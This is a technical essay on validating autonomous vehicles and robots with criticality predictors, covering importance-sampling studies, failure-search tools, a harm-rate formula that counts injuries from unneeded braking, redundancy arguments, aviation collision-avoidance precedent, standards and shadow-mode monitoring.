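In the best-known driving study of this kind, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues simulated a car in traffic based on recorded driving in Michigan. A criticality measure, designed to overestimate risk, identified the vehicle most likely to cause a crash within about a second and the manoeuvre that would cause it. A neural network then set the probability that this vehicle would carry out the manoeuvre. All other vehicles drove normally.

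The network had to intervene sparingly because a drive's weight is the product of the weights of all its manoeuvres, so frequent interventions make the weight vary enormously between drives. Feng and colleagues rewarded the network for reducing the variance of the estimated crash rate. They also trained it only on critical moments, since rare events are otherwise lost among uneventful data. This removed more than 99 per cent of the steps from the training data.

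In Feng and colleagues' tests on a two-lane motorway, the car crashed once every 6.3 million 400-metre drives in ordinary traffic and once every 312 in the trained traffic. After weighting, the crash rates agreed within the precision of the tests. Reaching the chosen precision took 190 million drives in ordinary traffic but 91,000 in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer.

Crashes were about 20,000 times as common, so the reduction in testing was much smaller than the increase in crashes. By the general formula above, about 9,300 drives would have been enough with equal weights. The actual number implies a c of about 3, so the uneven weights made the test programme ten times longer.

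The study also found that when the network learned from traffic it controlled itself, the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate, because the network could not learn from crashes it never staged. Feng and colleagues therefore collected the training data with a fixed rule that chose the dangerous manoeuvre with a probability of 1 per cent and normal driving otherwise. This resembles Hesterberg's remedy but applies to the training data rather than the final tests.

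The check against ordinary traffic was reasonably good for the total crash rate but weaker for individual types of crash. The 234 million ordinary drives would have contained only about 37 crashes, so an uncommon type may have appeared once or not at all. The trained traffic also worked for a second driving model without retraining, and cut the testing needed by a factor of about 1,000. A developer might be able to reuse such traffic after a software update, though the new software may have new weaknesses.

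Feng and colleagues then tested a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, about 100,000 times fewer than in ordinary traffic. The tests used simpler models of human driving, so the results do not give the car's crash rate on public roads. The car also received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the tests did not show whether its sensors would have detected them. The study did not cover weather or temporary changes such as roadworks.

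### Finding more failures with Foresee

*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Stocco and colleagues, 2025) uses prediction purely to search for failures. It presents Foresee, a tool that looks for near misses in simulated drives that ended safely. Foresee projects the car's path from its speed and rate of turn, then ranks the moments when another road user came close to that path. It cuts out a few seconds around each of the highest-ranked moments and runs four variants of each segment. A variant may replace the nearest road user with a different model or change the steering of the nearest vehicle.

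Naziri and colleagues compared Foresee with random selection and with SelfOracle in tests of two driving systems, InterFuser and Transfuser. SelfOracle is a failure predictor that tries to reconstruct each camera image and treats a large error as a sign of unfamiliar conditions. The table gives the average number of collisions over three repetitions, with ten-second clips and up to four moments per drive.

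| Driving system | Random selection | SelfOracle | Foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 32.7 | 65.0 | 93.7 |
| Transfuser | 20.7 | 23.3 | 28.3 |
| Both | 53.3 | 88.3 | 122.0 |

Across both systems, Foresee found 128.7 per cent more failures than random selection and 38.1 per cent more than SelfOracle. Most of the advantage came from tests of InterFuser. On Transfuser, Foresee found 37 per cent more failures than random selection, a difference that Naziri and colleagues describe as a very small effect. The comparison with SelfOracle is somewhat unfair to SelfOracle, which was not built to choose tests. It flags unfamiliar scenes, and an ordinary car on a collision course may not look unfamiliar.

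Foresee also missed many failures. Naziri and colleagues ran an exhaustive search on InterFuser, testing variants around each second of every drive after the first few seconds. It found 233 collisions, and Foresee found 40 per cent as many. But Foresee took 6.4 hours instead of 66.5, so it found about four times as many collisions per hour. A developer with a week to fix bugs would probably prefer Foresee, while one who wants to know which kinds of failure remain would learn more from the exhaustive search. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) makes the same criticism of common search methods, which it says usually cover only a limited part of the possible failures.

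Foresee's collisions cannot be converted into a failure rate because nobody knows how often its variants would occur in traffic. The count may also be inflated by collisions that reveal no fault, since the steering change can take any value the simulator allows and could make another car swerve into the one under test in a way no driver could avoid.

A predictor can also replace some tests. In *High-Dimensional Fault Tolerance Testing of Highly Automated Vehicles Based on Low-Rank Models*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2024) simulated about 7 per cent of 47,500 combinations of scenario and fault and predicted the outcomes of the rest. They report a precision of 99.3 per cent and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 91.1 per cent. These figures imply a recall of about 84 per cent, so a developer who simulated only the predicted failures would miss about one dangerous fault in six.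 The car in this study used a simple driving formula, and commercial software may be harder to predict.

### A test on commercial truck software

Most of these methods find failures more easily in academic driving software, which fails more often than commercial software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while random noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

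In 2,000 runs with ordinary random noise, the truck never crashed. Warner and colleagues then trained two search methods and evaluated each on 300 runs. Adaptive stress testing (AST), which uses reinforcement learning to find noise that causes a crash, produced collisions in 94.6 per cent of runs. Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), which repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous noise found so far, produced them in 3.1 per cent.

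AST's much higher figure does not make it better for every purpose, because it kept finding variations on a similar pattern, with noise that was vastly less likely than DiFS's under the assumed noise model. DiFS found only nine collisions, but they were more varied and more plausible. Warner and colleagues judged four of the nine unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could. The other five pointed to faults in the planner.

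Neither percentage estimates how often the truck would crash. Warner and colleagues do not report a weighted failure rate, despite the title of their paper. None of the 2,000 random runs ended in a collision, which gives a 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the collision rate of about 0.15 per cent, or one in 670 cut-ins. This limit applies only to the assumed noise.

That noise model is also not based on measurements. Warner and colleagues treat it as the largest error a sensor meeting its specification may have, and argue that a real truck with such a sensor should be at least as safe. This seems too optimistic, because their model treats the errors at successive moments as independent. They found that a cut-in collision required a persistent bias to the left. Independent errors rarely produce such a bias, but a misaligned sensor could produce it on every trip, even if each error stayed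 within the specification.

### A small test set with weights

A third party that can afford only a few dozen tests may still want to estimate the accident rate. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) selected 118 cases from a pool of 55,920 normal driving segments and 90 crashes, all from the SHRP2 study of ordinary drivers. Their method spreads the cases widely enough to include rare, risky situations, then weights each case so that the set as a whole resembles ordinary driving. The test outcomes are used to calculate a risk score relative to human drivers, where 2.5 means that the system is 2.5 times as risky.

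With so few tests, a single heavily weighted failure could change the score considerably. The pool also reflects human mistakes, and software can fail differently. Naziri and colleagues found that Apollo, an industrial driving system, could respond to a vehicle edging into its lane by swerving from side to side until it left the lane and hit a wall or pole. A test set based on human crashes might contain no such case. A developer could add such cases from a failure search, but would need to know how often they occur in traffic before using them in the accident-rate estimate that a safety case relies on.

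## Making the predictor part of a safety case

Once engineers have estimated how often a machine causes harm, they can work out how much a predictor running on it would change that rate. A safety case needs this figure because recall and precision describe only the warnings, while injuries depend on what the machine does after them. The predictor's correct warnings prevent some harm, and its unneeded responses cause some:

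new harm rate = λ(1 − r × e) + f × h

Here λ is the number of harmful events per hour without the predictor, r is the share of those events that the predictor warns of early enough for the response, and e is the chance that the response then prevents the harm. Unneeded responses occur f times per hour, and each has a chance h of causing harm.

Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, say that a self-driving car would need an accident rate below 0.00001 per hour, or one in 100,000 hours, to match the average driver in Germany. If λ has this value, r is 0.9 and e is 0.8, the predictor prevents 72 per cent of the harm, which leaves 0.0000028 per hour. But if the car also makes one unneeded response an hour, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of causing harm, the total rises to 0.0000128 per hour, which is 28 per cent higher than without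 the predictor.

The predictor reduces harm only if:

f × h < λ × r × e

In this example, f has to stay below 0.72 per hour. If a better driving program cuts λ to a tenth of its value, the limit falls to 0.072 per hour, or about one unneeded response every 14 hours. A predictor that made an early prototype safer could therefore make a later version of the system more dangerous, even if the predictor performs as well as before.

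A milder response to alarms can turn a net increase in harm into a net reduction. Kuhn's later predictor for BMW would raise up to 54 false alarms an hour. If each led to a hard stop with the same h, the unneeded stops alone would cause up to 54 times the car's original harm. If the car instead slowed only slightly, lowering h to one in 100 million and e to 0.5, the harm rate would be about 0.000006 per hour, 40 per cent below the original.

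The formula assumes that both kinds of harm are equally severe. Popov and colleagues separate serious accidents from minor ones at 15 m/s (54 km/h). A developer can do the same and calculate the two rates separately, since hard braking might prevent serious collisions but cause additional minor ones.

### The claim and its evidence

A developer might claim that the predictor and its braking response will halve the rate of injury collisions on certain motorways in daylight. This claim is narrower than saying the car is safe, because safety also depends on λ being low enough to begin with. Each quantity in the formula needs its own evidence. In the table, "main system" means the software that normally controls the machine.

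| Quantity | Suitable evidence | A mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| λ, harm per hour without the predictor | Service records or weighted simulations with the predictor's responses switched off | Leaving out harm that the predictor prevented |
| r, recall with enough lead time | Independent critical events that the main system failed to handle | Testing mostly on events that the main system can handle |
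| e, effectiveness of the response | Replays and track tests that start at the moment of the warning | Assuming better grip or faster drivers than the stated use provides |
| f, unneeded responses per hour | Long, continuous recordings of ordinary operation | Counting false alarms in selected clips |
| h, chance that an unneeded response does harm | Records and simulations of unneeded responses in traffic | Assuming that a stop is always safe |

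Shadow mode can provide much of the evidence for r and f, but none for e or h, because the machine never responds to the warnings. A high r also does not imply a high e. In the model by Popov and colleagues, some hazards end in an accident even though the car detects them in time, for example when another vehicle cuts in too closely.

The predictor can also change λ. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, warns that many drivers trust partial automation too much and that supervising it is monotonous. A driver who expects a warning before every danger may watch the road less, and would then be more likely to crash when the predictor misses something. A developer therefore cannot simply take λ from a period when drivers knew they had no predictor.

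### Injuries from unneeded braking

In April 2024, two motorcyclists ran into the back of test cars belonging to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Zoox described the crashes in a recall document filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. In Las Vegas, the car braked too hard for a cyclist beside it while a motorcyclist was apparently trying to overtake. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist approached quickly between lanes, and the car's software "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked, which led to the crash.

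Both motorcyclists suffered injuries, according to Claims Journal (2025), and Zoox recalled 258 vehicles to correct the software. Zoox had argued that the problem was too rare and too mild to count as a safety defect. It reported no further cases after the second crash, but it had introduced temporary safeguards within a day of each crash and later updated the software. The absence of further cases therefore does not show how dangerous the original software was.

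Hard braking can also injure people inside the car without a collision. In 2026, TechCrunch published workplace-safety data on test drivers for Waymo and Zoox. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. One driver in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason.

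Some of this braking was necessary. SlashGear describes another long absence that began when a car braked for children in its path. But Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that sudden braking was the most common cause of injury and that the cars often braked for nonexistent debris. It also says that narrow reporting rules make the data incomplete. The injury counts show that h is above zero, but a developer cannot calculate h from them without knowing how many times the cars braked unnecessarily.

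Complaints about ordinary cars allow a very rough estimate of how often unneeded braking leads to a crash. In January 2025, NHTSA extended an investigation into automatic emergency braking in about 295,000 Honda cars. The agency had 475 reports of braking without an apparent reason, including three crashes (0.6 per cent). A separate investigation covers almost 3 million cars, according to Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles*. By April 2024, NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints in that investigation, 31 of which alleged a crash (2.4 per cent).

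These shares probably overstate h greatly. Owners are more likely to report a crash than a brief fright, one report may cover several false activations, and the reports are allegations. Even if h were a hundredth of the lower share, it would be about six in 100,000. With the earlier values of λ, r and e, the limit would then be one unneeded hard braking in about nine hours. At the full 0.6 per cent, the limit would be one in about 880 hours.

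Unnecessary caution matters more as the main system improves. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026. Human drivers' mistakes seem to have caused most of them. When Waymo's software made a mistake, it was almost always excessive caution, such as stopping on a freeway.

The value of h also depends on when the false alarms occur. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a 1997 American Airlines flight whose pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls. The aircraft was rolling so fast that a monitor flagged the measurements as implausible and registered a failed data connection. This triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instrument displays for a while. The same violent motion made the situation dangerous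 and caused the false alarm, so an average h from calm flights would have been far too low.

A driving predictor may have the same weakness if it raises most of its false alarms in dense traffic, where a sudden stop is most dangerous. Suppose 90 per cent of unneeded stops happen on quiet roads, where h is 1 in a million, and 10 per cent in dense traffic, where h is 100 in a million. Overall h is then about 11 in a million, and dense traffic accounts for more than 90 per cent of it. A developer who tested only on quiet roads would underestimate h by a factor of about 11.

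The value of h for a single stop also does not cover a whole fleet stopping at once. Engadget reports that a malfunction in Wuhan, China, left at least 100 robotaxis standing in the road. If fog triggered the same false alarm across a fleet, the stopped cars could similarly block a city's streets, including for ambulances.

### When the predictor fails with the main system

A predictor can prevent harm only where the main system would otherwise have failed, so r has to be the recall in those cases. Suppose a predictor catches 90 per cent of the hazards in a broad test set. Among 100 hazards that the main system fails to handle, 60 involve planning errors, and the predictor catches 57 of them. The other 40 involve objects that the camera does not show clearly, and the predictor, which uses the same camera, catches only 10. So r is 0.67 rather than 0.9. With e at 0.8, the remaining harm is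 0.0000046 per hour instead of 0.0000028, before adding harm from false alarms.

Littlewood and Rushby explain why two systems tend to fail together even if separate teams build them. Some situations are harder than others, so if one system fails, the situation is probably a hard one and the other system is more likely to fail too. Suppose 1 per cent of hazards are hard, and each system fails on a tenth of the hard ones and none of the easy ones. Each then fails on one hazard in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both would fail on one hazard in a million. Instead, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, 100 times as often.

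The general formula adds the covariance of the two systems' failure probabilities, which measures how far both tend to be high in the same situations:

P(both fail) = P(main fails) × P(predictor fails) + covariance

The covariance is hard to estimate. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, a later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, again warns against simply multiplying the two failure probabilities.

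A predictor and the system it monitors are more likely to fail together if they share a sensor or training data. Engadget reports that Zoox recalled more than a hundred vehicles in July 2026 because the vehicles failed to identify smoke. A predictor trained on the same recordings as the driving software might have had too few examples of smoke to recognise the danger. Detectors such as *SAFE* use a robot policy's internal activity, so they depend on the policy's camera and network and cannot warn of an object that has no effect on the network.

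Dependence on the main system also has the advantage that the predictor can learn that system's particular weaknesses. The recall of Kuhn's predictor, for example, was measured on real disengagements of BMW's cars, so it is more relevant than recall on hazards staged without regard to the main system. A developer can also sort the main system's failures by cause and report recall for each cause. To test whether the predictor fails at the same time as the main system, the developer can cover a camera or corrupt its images.

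A very simple monitor allows a different argument. Littlewood and Rushby developed it after one of them had worked on the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The station has a software-based protection system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired one, and either can shut down the reactor. Software of that size almost certainly contains faults, so assessors ask how often it will fail. The simple system might contain no design faults at all, so they can ask how likely that is. A faultless system never fails through bad design, however hard the situation, which gives:

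P(both fail) ≤ P(complex system fails) × P(simple system contains a fault)

This holds even if a faulty simple system fails every time the complex one does. Assessors then add an allowance for causes of failure that affect both systems, such as a misunderstood safety requirement. In Littlewood and Rushby's example, the complex system fails once in 1,000 demands, the simple one has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault, and the allowance is one in 100,000. The total is about two in 100,000. Shared causes account for half of that, so improving either system could at best halve the total.

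A learned predictor cannot use this argument, because a recall of 0.9 means it is known to miss one event in ten. Littlewood and Rushby also point out that even a faultless monitor is only as good as the property it checks. A developer could still combine the two approaches by adding a simple, verified distance check that triggers braking even if the learned predictor gives no warning. The check would need its own sensor, or the safety case would at least have to account for failures of the shared one.

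The connection between a monitor and its alarm also matters. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device could detect the low fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its signal unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of them could no longer send commands to the pumps but still counted as working. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added the condition to avoid false alarms. A car that brakes only if its main perception system confirms the predictor's warning would have the same flaw.

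### The precedent in aircraft collision avoidance

Aviation has long used a predictor of rare collisions whose safety case covers both the harm it prevents and the harm it causes. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) sends radio signals to nearby aircraft and uses the replies from their transponders to obtain their range and altitude. If another aircraft is likely to come too close soon, TCAS issues an instruction to climb or descend. ACAS X, a newer family of systems, selects its instructions from a table computed in advance to balance the risk of collision against the disruption of unnecessary alerts.

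Real mid-air collisions are far too rare to measure the benefit directly. Analysts instead build an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft move when they pass close to each other, based on radar recordings. They simulate a large number of encounters from the model, first without the system and then with it. The usual critical event is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The main result is the risk ratio:

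risk ratio = near collisions with the system / near collisions without it

Suppose 100 of 10,000 simulated encounters end in a near collision without the system. With it, 12 of those 100 still do, and three otherwise safe encounters become near collisions because an aircraft climbed or descended into danger. The risk ratio is the 12 unresolved plus the three induced near collisions, divided by the original 100, or 0.15. A system that left only five unresolved but induced 20 would have a ratio of 0.25, although it resolved more of the original near collisions.

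Dividing the harm formula by λ gives the same measure for a car:

risk ratio = (1 − r × e) + f × h / λ

The first part is the unresolved risk, which is 0.28 in the opening example, and the second is the induced risk, which is 1.00. Reporting both would show a regulator that the developer should reduce unneeded braking before trying to raise recall.

The simulations also need a realistic model of the pilots. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. TCAS had told one crew to climb, but they followed an air traffic controller who had told them to descend. The other crew also descended, as their TCAS instructed. The warning came in time, but the response failed because the first crew had conflicting instructions. A remote operator and a car's own fallback could conflict in the same way unless the designer decides in advance which has priority.

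Shared causes of failure can also affect aircraft collision avoidance. If an aircraft's transponder reports the wrong altitude, the error can mislead both the air traffic controller and TCAS. Street traffic is much harder to model than most encounters in the air. Two airliners have limited ways to manoeuvre and usually carry transponders, while a street may contain dozens of people who can change direction at any moment and transmit nothing. A developer can therefore use the same calculation for cars, but with less confidence in the result. The developer would have to show that the simulated encounters resemble real ones in the cases that produce most of the harm.

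### How many critical events a claim needs

The number of independent events in the test limits the recall a developer can claim. As with a conformal threshold, 59 events without a miss support a claim of recall above 95 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A claim of recall above 99 per cent at the same confidence requires 299 events without a miss, and each miss raises the number of events needed for either claim.

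| Misses in the test | Events needed for recall above 90% | Above 95% | Above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The developer has to fix the number of events in advance, since continuing to test until the result looks good would invalidate the confidence level. The events also have to be new to the predictor. The resulting claim applies to one finished predictor, whereas the basic conformal guarantee holds only on average.

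At a harm rate of 0.00001 per hour, collecting 59 events would take about 5.9 million hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 3,000 hours a year, would need about two years. Collecting 299 events would take the same fleet about ten years, and an update to the driving software during that time could make the earlier events less relevant. Developers will therefore have to rely partly on near misses and simulations. Simulating 299 crashes may take only an afternoon, but by themselves these crashes support only a claim about recall in the simulator.

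Gathering the extra events may not be the best use of effort. With e at 0.8, raising r from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts the remaining harm by 13 per cent, from 0.0000024 to 0.0000021 per hour. Keeping r at 0.95 and improving the fallback response so that e rises to 0.9 would instead cut it by 40 per cent. The developer would also need only a fifth as many events to support a claimed recall of 0.95 as to support one of 0.99.

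The claim about unneeded responses can require even more evidence. By the same 3/m limit as for ordinary test trips, showing that h is below one in 100,000 takes 300,000 independent unneeded responses without harm. The developer can instead measure f × h directly, but showing that it is below one in a million hours takes 3 million hours without harm from an unneeded response. Littlewood and Rushby find a similar imbalance for aircraft monitors. They suggest that a one in 1,000 chance of a fault that causes misses may be acceptable, but that the chance of a fault that causes false alarms should be one in a million. The stricter figure isn't needed if a false alarm does little harm or testing shows it to be very unlikely.

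The uncertainties also add up. Littlewood and Rushby cite a rule from other work for combining two such claims, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If a developer is 95 per cent confident that r is above 0.95 and 95 per cent confident that e is above 0.8, they can be at least 90 per cent confident that r × e is above 0.76. The full formula has five quantities, so 95 per cent confidence in each guarantees only 75 per cent confidence in the result. To guarantee 95 per cent overall, the developer could aim for 99 per cent confidence in each. Showing that recall is above 95 per cent would then require 90 events without a miss, instead of 59.

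### Standards and regulation

Runtime monitoring checks a machine while it operates, so that it can respond to danger at once. In-service monitoring collects data from machines in use to find out whether they remain as safe as their developer claimed. A criticality predictor can do runtime monitoring and supply data for in-service monitoring, but a manufacturer can also do in-service monitoring without a predictor, by collecting reports of crashes and other incidents.

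ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise from a road vehicle's limitations, such as a camera's inability to see through smoke, rather than from broken parts. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) summarises the standard's requirements for developers before release, which are to identify the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, reduce the risk, test the known scenarios and look for unknown ones. The standard also covers activities after release, including field monitoring. A developer who uses a predictor to reduce a risk should apply the same process to the predictor, by looking for the conditions that make it miss events or trigger unnecessary braking.

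ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including measures during operation. Hodge and colleagues describe it as setting safety objectives without prescribing how to meet them. Developers therefore have to justify their own choice of recall and false-alarm rate. Hodge and colleagues also criticise the common practice of measuring recall and precision on a fixed data set, because a good average can hide failures in particular conditions.

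UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is centered on the safety case. It calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show when a claim in the safety case no longer holds. An obvious indicator for a predictor would be the rate of unneeded responses. If the safety case assumes one per 100 hours and the fleet records one per 20 hours, the argument needs revision even if nobody has been hurt.

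The UN regulation on fully autonomous driving systems, which is not yet in force, requires a safety case as well as in-service monitoring and reporting. Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, already applies, but meeting its timing rules would not show that a predictor lowers the harm rate.

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report crashes, and NHTSA introduced a similar national requirement in 2021, according to IIHS. Crash reports can help to estimate λ, but they are a poor source for f and h, because a car that brakes for debris that isn't there can sprain its test driver's neck without crashing. TechCrunch found the injuries to test drivers in workplace-safety records instead. To support claims about f and h, a developer has to log every automatic response, including those that seem to have done no harm, and find out what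 happened to the people in and around the car.

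## Keeping the predictor trustworthy in operation

Once a car acts on its predictor's warnings, its log is poor evidence of how good those warnings are. Suppose a fleet meets 100 situations that would each end in a collision if the car did nothing. The predictor warns of 90 of them and also raises 900 false alarms. The car brakes after every warning and prevents 72 of the 90 collisions. The log then contains 28 collisions, 18 with a warning and 10 without.

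| | True value | Value from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90 / 100 = 90% | 18 / 28 = 64% |
| Precision | 90 / 990 = 9.1% | 18 / 990 = 1.8% |

Effective braking lowers the predictor's measured recall, because collisions that were predicted and then prevented don't appear in the log as collisions. If braking had prevented all 90 collisions that the predictor warned of, the log would contain only the ten that came without a warning, and the measured recall would be zero.

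Retraining on such a log can teach the classifier to stop warning of dangerous situations, because the 72 prevented collisions look like safe driving and may be labeled as safe examples. Developers should label these outcomes "unknown" and either leave the cases out of the training data or estimate what would have happened without the warning.

### Shadow mode in practice

Shadow mode avoids the problem because the car does not respond to the warnings, so the developer can compare them with what happened.

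This works only if no temporary safeguard prevents the event. A test driver who takes over hides what would have happened, just as automatic braking does. Other road users also brake and swerve to avoid collisions, but they will still do so when the predictor goes live, so the measured risk should reflect their actions.

The developer also has to assume that the car and its surroundings will stay the same after the trial. This assumption is easier to defend for the false-alarm rate than for recall. If a predictor raises one false alarm an hour and the alarms are independent, 1,000 hours are enough to measure the rate to within about 6 per cent. Measuring recall takes far longer, and the driving software may change several times in the meantime.

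If the predictor is good, a long shadow period raises a moral problem, because the developer is withholding warnings that could prevent injuries. One compromise is to activate the mildest response first, so that the car slows slightly after a warning while the full stop remains in shadow mode.

A developer can also keep measuring precision after launch, as in shadow mode, by withholding a mild response to some warnings at random. Suppose the fleet ignores one warning in ten, and 9 of 100 ignored warnings lead to emergency braking. If emergency braking is the event being predicted, the estimated precision is 9 per cent, with a standard error of about three percentage points. The ignored warnings must be chosen at random, because ignoring only the weakest would underestimate the predictor's precision. The method is defensible only if another safeguard, such as the emergency brake, stays active.

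A new version of the predictor can run alongside the live one without the car acting on its warnings. The two versions can be compared fairly only until the car first responds to a warning from the live version, because braking changes the scene that the new version receives as input.

### Re-simulating what would have happened

When the car has already acted on a warning, an engineer can load the recorded scene into a simulator, remove the car's response and let the driving software continue. Repeating this with different reactions from other road users gives an estimate of how often the predicted event would have happened without the response.

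The engineer needs the software version the car was running that day and a realistic model of everyone nearby. Replaying the other drivers' recorded movements is not enough, since the driver behind may have braked only because the car did. If the simulated car leaves its recorded path, the simulator also has to generate the images its cameras would have captured from the new path.

The comparison matters even when a response fails to prevent a collision. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, according to Engadget's *Waymos in Atlanta and San Antonio keep driving into flooded roads*. If those speeds are right, braking removed about seven eighths of the car's kinetic energy before the impact. A log that records only "collision" omits this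 reduction. How much credit the braking deserves depends on the simulated driver used for comparison, because one who reacts half a second later will hit the child harder than one who reacts at once.

Engineers can check the simulator on cases from shadow mode, where they know the outcome. They should include alarming moments that ended well. If 15 of 100 alarming moments led to a collision on the road but 30 do in the simulator, engineers who rely on it would count about twice as many prevented collisions as the predictor prevents.

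### Robot failure detectors in changed conditions

Even a predictor that passed its shadow trial can fail when conditions change. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested this on SAFE, the detector that reads the internal activity of a robot's control network. In simulation, the robot had to put a black bowl on a plate, while tasks for a real robot arm included putting a cube or a marker into a bowl. The researchers trained the detector under ordinary conditions, then tested it with changes such as clutter, new objects, and different lighting and starting positions.

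They remedy this by running the robot again with small, deliberate changes, such as putting a soft toy near the cube or rewording the instruction as "grab the cube and drop it inside the bowl". They then add these runs to the data for training the detector, the data for setting its threshold, or both. The table gives F1 scores averaged over nine threshold settings. π0, π0-FAST and OpenVLA are the robots' control networks.

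| Detector | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real | π0-FAST, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on every run | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Changed runs added to training | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Changed runs added to threshold setting | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Changed runs added to both | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

The extra runs helped in every setting, but on the real robot with π0, every version scored below an alarm that sounds on every run. That alarm scored well because failures were common. Its F1 of 0.73 implies that about 58 per cent of the test runs failed.

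On the real robot, SAFE did worst at strict settings, although in simulation with π0 it did best there. At the setting meant to allow false alarms on 10 per cent of successful runs, its F1 on the real robot with π0 was 0.17. Given the share of failed runs, its recall must have been roughly 9 to 16 per cent, depending on how many false alarms it raised. Adding changed runs to both stages raised recall to somewhere between 18 and 31 per cent. All the detectors in the table were tested under changed conditions, so the comparison measures how much the remedy helped but not how much the changes had reduced performance.

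More variety in the extra runs did not always improve prediction. For OpenVLA in simulation, adding reworded instructions to visual changes raised F1 from 0.922 to 0.959. For π0, combining the two gave the lowest area under the ROC curve of the three options. Adding other kinds of changes, such as new lighting and table textures, generally lowered the scores. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee of conformal prediction when conditions change.

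A sudden rise in alarms is easy to notice, even without knowing whether failures followed. A fall in recall is harder to detect because missed events produce no alarm. A robot operator can check a random sample of runs that raised no alarm, which is practical when failures are common and harmless. A car fleet has to look for near misses instead, defined independently of the predictor.

### When the main system is updated

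An update to the driving software can reduce a predictor's recall without any change to the predictor. Suppose the predictor catches 90 of 100 failures, and an update eliminates 80 of those 90. The predictor then catches 10 of the remaining 20, so its recall falls from 90% to 50%.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Failures of the main system | 100 | 20 |
| Caught by the predictor | 90 | 10 |
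| Missed | 10 | 10 |
| Recall | 90% | 50% |
| Precision, with 900 false alarms | 9.1% | 1.1% |

Recall has fallen, but the number of missed failures is the same as before. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) offers measures that separate these effects. Safety gain compares the system's safety with and without the monitor, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the service lost. If every caught failure is prevented, the safety gain here falls from 90 to 10 while the residual hazard stays at 10. The 900 unneeded responses also remain, and they may now cause more harm than the predictor prevents.

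An update can also make the whole vehicle less safe while making the main system safer. Suppose the main system has 100 failures, of which the predictor misses 10. An update that removes 80 of the caught failures and adds five that the predictor misses would reduce total failures to 25 but raise missed failures to 15. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) used a simulated car with a trained controller and a separate safety monitor. They found that further training of the controller could make the monitor less effective, and that a training step that made the controller safer could make the vehicle less safe.

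A software update to Waymo's robotaxis introduced a new kind of failure. The cars had long included features to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on to get out of its way while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo describes the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. A predictor trained on earlier failures would have had no examples of this one.

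Ordinary test driving would probably not have revealed the fault either. Waymo linked it to 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, when its fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. At that rate of roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles, 100,000 miles of testing would have had about an 8 per cent chance of producing at least one. Citations undercount violations, but staged encounters with school buses would still have been a much quicker test.

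Before releasing an update, a developer can rerun a library of old failures with the new software and check which ones remain and which of those the predictor catches. The library cannot contain failures that the update creates, so the predictor also needs a new period in shadow mode. If the predictor uses the main system's internal activations, it will usually need retraining, since the same activations may mean something different in the new network.

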